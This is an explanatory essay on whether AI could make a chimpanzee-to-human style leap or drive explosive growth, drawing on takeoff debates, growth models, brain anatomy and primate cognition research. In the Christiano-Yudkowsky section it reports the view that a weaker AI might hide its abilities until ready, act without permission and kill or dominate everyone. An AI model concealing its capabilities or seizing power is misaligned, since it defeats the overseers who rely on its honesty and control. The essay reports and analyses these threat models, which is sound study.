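# Could AI bring a leap or a growth explosion like the one from chimpanzees to humans?

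## What a leap and a growth explosion would be

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, and the two species still have similar brains, each with a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. The human brain is three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but it has no extra part for engineering. Yet only humans have writing, science and spacecraft. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a precedent. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites these anatomical facts as evidence that a modest improvement in an AI system could make it far more capable.

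People often say that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Magnus Vinding (2020) spells out this analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* in order to reject it. If it held, AI could do kinds of things that people can't, and people could understand its actions no better than a chimpanzee can understand politics or physics.

### Two claims in one comparison

One part of the comparison is that AI would make a *qualitative leap*, meaning that it would gain a new kind of ability rather than more of an existing one. The usual human examples are language and abstract concepts. Vinding calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees in physics a zero-to-one difference, because chimpanzees know none.

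In a growth explosion, output, technology or AI itself would begin to grow many times faster than it does now. Either a leap or a growth explosion could happen without the other. They are easy to confuse because humans made the leap and also went on to build a fast-growing economy.

Early humans made the leap without a growth explosion. Twenty thousand years ago, people had language and brains about as large as today's, but by modern standards their technology and output hardly grew. Rapid growth came only in the last few centuries, with no comparable change in the brain.

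The standard example of an explosion without a leap is a thought experiment by the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. A firm that wanted another skilled worker would then buy another computer, so the supply of labour could grow as fast as factories make computers. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in months. No worker would need to be cleverer than people alive today. Yudkowsky (2013) cites the model in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to distinguish a general economic speedup from an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid AI progress that feeds itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

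### Discontinuity and takeoff

A leap in kind is hard to measure, so much of the empirical work is on something narrower, called a *discontinuity*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, defines this as an advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) gives computer chess as an example. In 2007 the rating of the best chess programs rose in one step by as much as the earlier trend would have produced in a little over five years. These sizes are partly a matter of judgement, because somebody has to choose the measure and decide how to extend the old trend.

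The definition also leaves out new kinds of ability, which are what the chimpanzee comparison is about. When a measure goes from zero to a positive number, as when a new brand makes its first scooter, the jump counts as infinitely many years of past progress. AI Impacts therefore handles these cases separately, so we can't tell from a count of past discontinuities alone how often new kinds of ability appear. The group argues that any important new ability should show up in some broader measure that already existed. For example, an AI system with an economically revolutionary new trait should produce a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit.

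A smooth process can also produce a change in kind. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if the average is below one. The team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a few inches at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and settled again, until the last twelve inches brought the average to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes, though no part of the apparatus had changed abruptly, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares, at If Anyone Builds It, call this a threshold effect and suspect that human brains passed one as they slowly grew.

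*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the speed of this period from "timelines", which are about when advanced AI arrives. The two are independent, so a takeoff that starts in thirty years might still last only a week. In a *local takeoff*, one system or project outgrows the rest of the world, instead of a whole economy of AI systems and firms advancing together.

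### Explosive growth and its shape

The usual measure of growth is *gross world product*, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines *explosive growth* as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. According to his summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% growth and every two to three years at 30%.

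The 30% line marks how fast an economy grows, but economies also differ in how their growth rate changes over time. In exponential growth, the rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In *hyperbolic growth*, the rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to size, which gives dY/dt = kY², where Y is output and k is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. Both economies in this table start at size 1 and need 24 years for their first doubling.

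| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: total years | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 24 | 72 | 6 | 42 |
| 16 | 24 | 96 | 3 | 45 |
| 32 | 24 | 120 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 | 24 | 144 | 0.75 | 47.25 |

The hyperbolic economy passes Davidson's 30% threshold after about 44 years. Its doubling times keep shrinking and their sum approaches 48 years, so the formula makes output infinite at that date. That is physically impossible, so the formula must fail sometime before year 48, but it can't be used to work out when.

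Growth can also keep speeding up forever without output becoming infinite by a particular date. If successive doublings took 24, 12, 8 and 6 years (24 divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the total time would grow without limit, so output would be finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes such faster-than-exponential paths as important and neglected, and finds that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

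### Christiano's test, and an objection to it

People used "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different things until the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, and also expects a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

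"Slow" is relative here, since a doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, about six times the present rate. The hyperbolic economy in the table also counts as slow, because its output doubles between years 40 and 44 and first doubles within a single year between years 46 and 47. Its formula breaks down only eight years after the four-year doubling starts. An economy would fail the test if it went straight from 25-year doublings to a one-year doubling, with no four-year doubling in between. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

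The same rule works on any timescale, provided the earlier doubling takes four times as long as the later one. Daniel Kokotajlo applied it to past centuries for AI Impacts and found that growth nearly broke it. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. The rule still held because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year stretch.

Yudkowsky objects that world output is the wrong thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, he said he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought output tends to keep to its trend because regulation and institutional habit limit what new technology can do. For example, he said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that could design one in an hour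 would change little. An AI system strong enough to act without anybody's permission would not face that delay. A somewhat weaker one might hide its abilities until it was ready.

If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling of output under Christiano's test, Yudkowsky is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first. Besides speed, they also disagree about whether AI systems short of the most powerful will affect the world economy much. Christiano assumes these systems will be used widely enough to do so, while Yudkowsky thinks their effect may be barely noticeable. If Yudkowsky is right, steady output figures would not be evidence that a leap in ability was far off.

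### Two senses of "intelligence"

Several of these disagreements stem from an ambiguity in the word "intelligence." It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, such as memory, reasoning and speed of learning, or it can mean the power to achieve a wide range of goals, which also depends on tools and other people. Reaching the Moon, for example, takes good reasoning, but it also takes factories, instruments, written records and many thousands of people who each know a small part of the job.

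The gap between humans and chimpanzees is far wider in power than in cognitive ability. Humans do better on most cognitive tasks, though Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better working memory. Vinding attributes much of the gap in power to what people pass on to one another and to the tools they have built up over generations. AI Impacts finds it unclear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence and how much from the intelligence of groups. The distinction between ability and power matters for forecasts because a machine might reason better than every living person and still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to open. A society can also become more powerful without any of its members becoming cleverer.

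Talk of intelligence that "grows" raises a further difficulty. Gross world product, despite its faults, is measured in units, but a graph of intelligence would need a single scale on which every mind has a place. One popular scale, which Vinding criticises, puts chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, with room for AI at many hundreds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this way of thinking the linear model of intelligence and points out that exponential growth in intelligence makes no sense without it.

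### How the debate developed

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the argument about chimpanzees. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set it out in 1965 in a passage that Yudkowsky reprints. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He mentions neither apes nor economic output in the passage.

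*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which began as a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, introduced both ideas. Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he saw no reason why a small group of AI systems would be an exception. Yudkowsky replied that the same human brain had always done the work of science and technology. An AI able to redesign itself would change that, and its progress would then either stay flat or accelerate very quickly,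 which he called going "foom".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a takeoff would be local. Hanson expected that once machines could replace human workers, world output would double repeatedly, with each doubling taking between a month and a year. He based this on an analogy with earlier accelerations in economic history. Yudkowsky later made clear that he expects a leap that may never appear in growth figures.

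In 2018 Christiano took over the case for gradual change, arguing that slightly worse versions of a powerful AI would come first and would already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the 2021 exchange, reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Also in 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a large discontinuity near AGI. It found none that raised the odds above the very low rate for technologies in general, but left the question open.

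Yudkowsky and Soares still think that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds. If Anyone Builds It adds that their warning of human extinction does not depend on this, because a slow climb past human ability would also lead to extinction. Vinding considers a sudden local takeoff unlikely. He also objects to the comparison itself, arguing that culture explains as much of the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans as biology does.

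## What changed between chimpanzees and humans

### The split and the brain

The most recent genetic estimate is that the human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, a little later than the seven million that writers often quote. It comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025), which used nearly complete DNA sequences from six ape species. Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an extinct ancestor, and chimpanzees stand in for it because they seem to have changed less. In humans, the pelvis, knee, foot and hand all changed shape, as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli notes in *Of apes & men* (2004). He also warns against reading much into the familiar figure of 98.6% shared DNA. It measures matching letters in the genetic sequence, not matching genes, and a gene that both species have may be far more active in one of them.

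A human brain is about three and a half times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives weights of about 1.5 kilograms for the human brain and 400 grams for the chimpanzee brain, a ratio of nearly four. With the 1.35 kilograms that the primatologist Frans de Waal uses for the human brain in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* (2016), the ratio is 3.4. The neuron figures are 86 billion for humans and 28 billion for chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counted the human neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, but the chimpanzee figure is a prediction from brain size.

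The prediction is possible because primate brains follow a regular pattern. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is ten or eleven times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times as large, because rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons. A rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have only about 12 billion neurons. Humans have the number expected of a primate with a brain that size, divided among the main parts of the brain in the usual primate proportions. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and suggests that its large number of neurons may explain human mental abilities.

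The total number of neurons doesn't explain the difference well, though. Elephants have 257 billion, more than humans, although Herculano-Houzel had predicted that no animal would. Most of these are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) reports only 5.6 billion in the elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and cites an estimate of 8 billion for the chimpanzee's. Humans have about 16 billion there. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead of elephants, but it reduces their lead over chimpanzees to about two to one. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites three studies that each found some people with at least twice as many cortical neurons as others, though presumably all of them could talk.

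The other obvious candidate is the growth of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) reports that it makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, proportions that go back to the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. But when Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted neurons, they found no relative expansion of the prefrontal region in humans, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Human and chimpanzee brains also differ in wiring. Povinelli describes how Todd Preuss found an arrangement of cells in the human primary visual cortex that chimpanzees lack. Researchers had assumed that this area was nearly identical in all primates, so there may well be other differences that nobody has looked for.

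### What individuals can do

If a bigger brain made people better at everything, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing a working tool. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the share of correct responses.

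| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after it is moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Judging quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
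| Telling what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. The gap was by far the widest in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues take this as support for the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", the idea that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children then use to acquire everything else.

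Herrmann and colleagues admit that humans may instead be special in their ability to think about hidden causes, of which other people's intentions are one example. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. The ages also affect what the tie means, because the chimpanzees were nearly grown, at ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because school had not yet influenced them, but the children had already been talking for about a year.

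A later result further weakens the case against general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. Macaques and baboons have one to three billion cortical neurons, well below the estimate for chimpanzees. If the tests barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, they could also miss a real difference in general ability between a chimpanzee and a child. The gap in social learning is harder to dismiss.

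Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee at Kyoto University, beat people at one well-known task. He saw numerals scattered over a touchscreen, then white squares covered them and he had to tap the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, too short a time for the human eye to scan the screen, he was right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 40% for university students, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. Vinding's remark that chimpanzees have better working memory probably comes from this experiment, which Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007.

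Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised in many sessions. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both reached his level with five numerals. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version online as a game. Of about 170 players, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals. With nine numerals at the same speed, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player was right 18% of the time after 174 tries. According to de Waal, Ayumu gets nine right 80% of the time. So practice explains the original gap, but Ayumu still seems to be ahead on the longest lists.

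Ayumu's skill is close to taking a snapshot. Working memory usually means holding several things in mind while doing something with them, so his skill doesn't amount to better working memory in general. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, against about seven for adult humans. Two items is roughly what a four- or five-year-old child can hold. This estimate for chimpanzees may be too low. In The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which chimpanzees searched a set of boxes and had to avoid those they had already opened. The best performers remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

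### A difference of degree or of kind

Such scores can't show whether people have a kind of thinking that chimpanzees lack altogether. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that they do, and that Charles Darwin was wrong to call the mental difference between humans and other animals one of degree. They say the difference lies in reasoning about relations between relations. Picking the larger of two boxes requires understanding one relation, while seeing that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account requires comparing two relations whose parts look nothing alike. Analogy, algebra and much of science depend on this kind of reasoning. The claim is slightly weaker than it sounds, because *Darwin's mistake* says that humans and animals differ in "the degree" to which they approximate such reasoning.

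Povinelli had earlier argued instead that chimpanzees and humans both form concepts of things they can observe, such as faces, trees and threats, but that only humans form concepts of things nobody can observe, such as gravity, beliefs and gods. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two familiar people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children gestured to the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees showed no such preference.

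De Waal considers this approach mistaken. He cites the shared anatomy of the brain, and notes that biologists assume continuity between species whenever they study fear in rats to learn about phobias in people. He calls the belief in a sudden mental leap "Neo-Creationism", because it accepts evolution for the body but not the mind. He also notes that scholars have declared tool use, imitation and an understanding of other minds to be uniquely human, and then had to withdraw these claims as evidence from apes came in. He compares the two species to an iceberg, with a few dozen differences at the tip and a mass of similarities below.

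Research since Povinelli's essay has mostly supported de Waal. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes experiments in which a person holds a false belief about where an object is. Chimpanzees look towards the place where the person will wrongly search, even though they know the object has gone. The review also reports that chimpanzees take account of what others can see when warning them of something. Povinelli could reply that a chimpanzee might have learned how individuals behave after turning their heads in a certain direction, without any idea of what "seeing" is. He thinks humans kept this older system and added a new one, so the two species would often behave in the same way for different reasons. That makes his view hard to test, except with tasks where the two systems would lead to different behaviour.

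De Waal's argument from anatomy isn't decisive either. Fermi's reactor also had the same parts before and after its reaction became self-sustaining. Nobody has shown an ape proving a theorem or explaining an eclipse, and that difference between apes and humans could have arisen even if the brain evolved continuously.

Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, suggest how a large difference could have grown from a smaller one. They agree that relational thinking is central to human intelligence, but they give equal weight to language and other symbols. Words for relations make the relations easier to notice and compare, and comparing things helps children learn more words. If these two abilities strengthen each other, an adult's power of abstraction is partly innate and partly the result of what earlier speakers built into the language.

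### How knowledge accumulates

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent. For example, making a bow and arrows requires knowing which wood bends without breaking, how to dry it, how to make a string that holds and how to fix feathers to an arrow. Few people would work all of this out alone, but someone who grows up among archers can learn it in a few years and perhaps add an improvement.

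In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo names three skills that make this possible: imitation, teaching and language. Imitation lets a learner reproduce steps without knowing why they work. A teacher can slow down and correct mistakes. Language lets people pass on knowledge of things that are not present, such as a poisonous plant that grows in another valley. Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack these cultural skills.

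Small differences in copying accuracy have large effects on how long a skill survives. Suppose each person who learns a skill teaches it to one other person, and each transmission succeeds with probability p. The chain of teaching breaks at exactly step n with probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p), so it lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, counting the one that fails. At 90% accuracy that is 10 steps and at 95% it is 20, so halving the error rate doubles the average length of the chain. The last column of the table gives the chance, p²⁰, that a skill survives twenty transmissions, or about 500 years at one per generation.

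| Chance that each copy succeeds | Average length of the chain | Chance of surviving 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 steps | 1% |
| 90% | 10 steps | 12% |
| 95% | 20 steps | 36% |
| 99% | 100 steps | 82% |

The longer a skill lasts, the more likely someone is to improve it. If a useful improvement appears once in fifteen generations, people who copy with 90% accuracy will usually lose the skill first. At 99% accuracy, they will usually still have it and can go on to the next improvement. Ngo cites experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland which suggest that the value of culture rises steeply with copying accuracy. A modest gain in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more useful to human ancestors.

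Group size matters for a similar reason. Suppose five young people watch each expert, each learner has a 50% chance of picking up the skill, and one success is enough to keep it going. All five fail one time in 32, so the average chain lasts 32 steps, longer than with a single learner who succeeds 95% of the time. This assumes that the learners' failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if the expert were a bad teacher. Still, it illustrates how a large group can keep knowledge that a small group with the same brains would lose. Ngo mentions the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's view that human brains grew to handle larger groups.

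If culture is so useful, why do other animals have so little of it? One possible reason is that culture helps only once animals are already good at copying each other. Ngo gives nearly equal weight to a second reason, that evolution mainly favours traits that benefit the individual, and the first animal to speak gains nothing without a listener. Listeners must also be able to trust what they hear. He adds that animals have overcome such obstacles to other kinds of cooperation, often by cooperating with relatives first, so this reason may not be enough to explain the difference.

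Recent experiments have narrowed what is unique about human social learning. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that dispensed food after a sequence of actions. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open it. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues used a two-step box that gave a reward only after the second step. No bee opened it unaided, and the experimenters could train the first demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. A third of the bees that watched these demonstrators learned to open the box without ever getting that extra reward.

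So chimpanzees, and even bumblebees, can learn from others a technique they fail to invent. In both experiments, however, people supplied the technique, and neither study followed it over generations to see whether the animals would improve it. Most of the chimpanzees didn't learn it, which fits their low score for learning by demonstration in Herrmann and colleagues' tests.

### On which clock was the change sudden?

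The archaeological record gives rough dates for the main steps. The table is based on a chimpanzee-human split six million years ago and a generation of 25 years.

| Change | Years ago | Share of the time since the split | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 55% | 132,000 |
| Hand axes | 1.8 million | 30% | 72,000 |
| Stone tools too complex for one inventor | 600,000 | 10% | 24,000 |
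| Roughly modern anatomy | 300,000 | 5% | 12,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.2% | 480 |
| Industry | 250 | 0.004% | 10 |

Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault dated complex tools in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024) by counting the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. They compared these with the tools of other primates and with stone tools made by inexperienced people in experiments. The ancient tools clearly exceeded what individuals could manage without cumulative culture only after about 600,000 years ago. Cumulative culture may have begun earlier, since wood, hides and speech leave few traces. Herrmann and colleagues also favour a late start. They doubt that *Homo erectus*, an ancestor with a mid-sized brain, had the crucial social skills one to two million years ago, because its groups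 left few signs of different cultures.

Brains grew over a much longer period. Herculano-Houzel applied the primate pattern to the skulls of extinct relatives and estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relative *Paranthropus*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and for *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that lived around the time of the first complex tools. If the growth from 30 to 86 billion took three million years, the average increase was less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. The pace may have been uneven, but any gain in intelligence from one generation to the next would have been too small to notice.

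The extra neurons also needed energy. Each billion uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the whole human brain uses about 516, a quarter of the body's total. An ape on a raw diet already spends much of its day eating, which limits how many neurons it can feed. Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy, may have removed this limit. If so, part of the brain's growth depended on a technique that people probably had to learn from each other.

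Whether the change was sudden therefore depends on the timescale. Compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have existed, everything in the table happened recently, and a new kind of animal took over the planet almost at once. Measured in generations, the brain grew extremely slowly. Human power grew fast even by the standard of recorded history, but that growth came late. People with roughly modern anatomy lived for about 288,000 years, or 96% of their time on Earth, before anyone farmed.

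For this reason Vinding places the leap between early humans and people today, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans. He presumes that the first humans could have learned modern mathematics if someone had been there to teach them. That is plausible, but skulls can't confirm it, and archaeologists couldn't detect a change in brain wiring after 300,000 years ago. His dating fits science and industry better than language, which must be much older than farming because every known human society has it.

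### Better brains or better transmission

Better transmission explains the late timing. If Neanderthal groups were too small or too scattered to keep and combine what they knew, it also explains why Neanderthals never built cities, even though their brains were slightly larger than those of people today. Herrmann and colleagues expect that even a human child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the abilities we think of as distinctively human.

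Access to culture isn't enough either. The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with their human carers, yet they learned almost nothing from watching a demonstration. Only a difference in the brain can explain this, whether in the number of neurons, the wiring, or a small inborn preference for attending to other people that shapes everything a child learns afterwards.

The two explanations are also connected. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve brains that are better at learning in general, although two species can differ for many other reasons.

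Brains have changed little in the last 12,000 years, so accumulated knowledge and larger, better connected populations must account for nearly all of the growth in what people can do over that time. The causes are much harder to separate for the period from about 600,000 to 300,000 years ago, because brains were growing while toolmaking was improving. Larger brains may have helped people copy skills more accurately, and more accurate copying would have made a larger brain worth feeding.

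## Whether the human case predicts a jump in AI

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that human evolution is evidence that a small change to an AI system could make it vastly more capable.

1. Few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, because natural selection adds genes slowly.
2. Humans outdo chimpanzees in a very wide range of fields. Many of these, such as metallurgy and nuclear physics, played no part in the lives of early humans, so natural selection can't have produced a separate talent for each.
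3. A few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore have improved its abilities in all these fields together.
4. The reason lies in how minds work, and not just in how humans happened to evolve. Some small changes to the design of a mind bring very large and general gains.
5. AI developers may come across such a change, and an AI system would then become far more capable in a short time.

Yudkowsky grants that people needed writing, mathematics and other inventions before they could build a nuclear power station. But these inventions needed no new genes, so they could arrive very quickly by evolutionary standards. He also claims only that a route like evolution's exists, not that AI must take it.

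To put the first premise in numbers, suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average. Its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6%, and Yudkowsky calculates that the spread takes 875 generations. About 240,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, which is enough time for about 270 such mutations in a row if each helped only after the previous one had spread. Selection can spread many independent mutations at once, so the total could be much larger, but there was little time to build complicated new machinery in which each part depends on earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

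### The argument from brain size

In 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that brain size alone explains much of the improvement from *Australopithecus* to humans. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times as large had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He concluded that most of the improvement must have been in the brain's algorithms, the way it processes information.

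Better algorithms could have made brains smaller. Energy that an animal spends on its brain can't go to other uses, such as its immune system. Natural selection would shift energy between them until a little more did equal good in either. Suppose a brain uses 20% of the body's energy, and a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink and free the energy for other uses, but if it brings a large benefit, the brain should grow, because the same energy now supports more thinking.

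Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of human ancestors' brains that larger brains must have brought noticeably better thinking, and that better thinking must have brought noticeably more offspring. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total when they can use it more efficiently.

Human evolution counts against the pessimistic view that every further step in AI's intelligence will need exponentially more computing power. Modern humans evolved from *Australopithecus* through better algorithms and brains only a few times as large.

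Yudkowsky admits that the argument doesn't quantify how much cleverer a larger brain is. It also can't be confidently extended beyond present-day humans. Human brains stopped growing during evolution, and Neanderthals had slightly larger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that the size of the birth canal was a pressing limit on further useful growth, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. He allows that the benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent.

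The benefits of intelligence in this argument are also benefits to reproduction, which may differ from benefits to science. Yudkowsky gives the example of people competing for the cleverest mate, where being slightly cleverer would bring many more children even if it hardly helped with anything else.

Another objection is that intelligence improved so much only because selection for it became much stronger. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably became stronger, since rivalry between humans depends more on brains than rivalry between scorpions does. Still, a mutation with a tiny benefit usually dies out by chance, so each one that spread must have helped appreciably. He adds that if progress had become steadily harder, other species should have had time to catch up. Yet only humans have language, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has far better poison than all the rest.

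Luck might also explain the human case, since nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Yudkowsky responds with an analogy in which many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at times spread fairly evenly over the five hours, however hard each lock was. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread over the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Luck may have been necessary earlier, for instance in the origin of complex cells.

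This evidence bears on AI only if engineers find the same steps easy. Yudkowsky expects them to find the steps easier than natural selection did, because engineers can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, because a half-formed wheel is no use to an animal. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution did far more of its work before *Homo erectus* appeared than after.

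### Christiano's objection

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. His own case for gradual change assumes that people can build a worse version of something before a better one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a better one. The second assumption would be false if the slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, because it would be useless for science or engineering. Its developers would then see little return until they suddenly got past that stage.

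Christiano has a different explanation for why chimpanzees are useless at science. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that could feed themselves, avoid danger and get on with their group, and none of this required technology. A longer version of the argument, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives two reasons why selection did not favour an ability that would have been so useful. Natural selection can't favour a trait because it will help descendants a thousand generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, while the large benefits of culture go to the group.

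When a process steadily improves one trait, other traits can change abruptly. Christiano thinks technology and culture changed this way in human evolution. AI developers, however, will select for usefulness throughout, so he expects it to rise without a comparable jump. An AI system at the chimpanzee stage would then be very different from a chimpanzee. Writing in 2018, he thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

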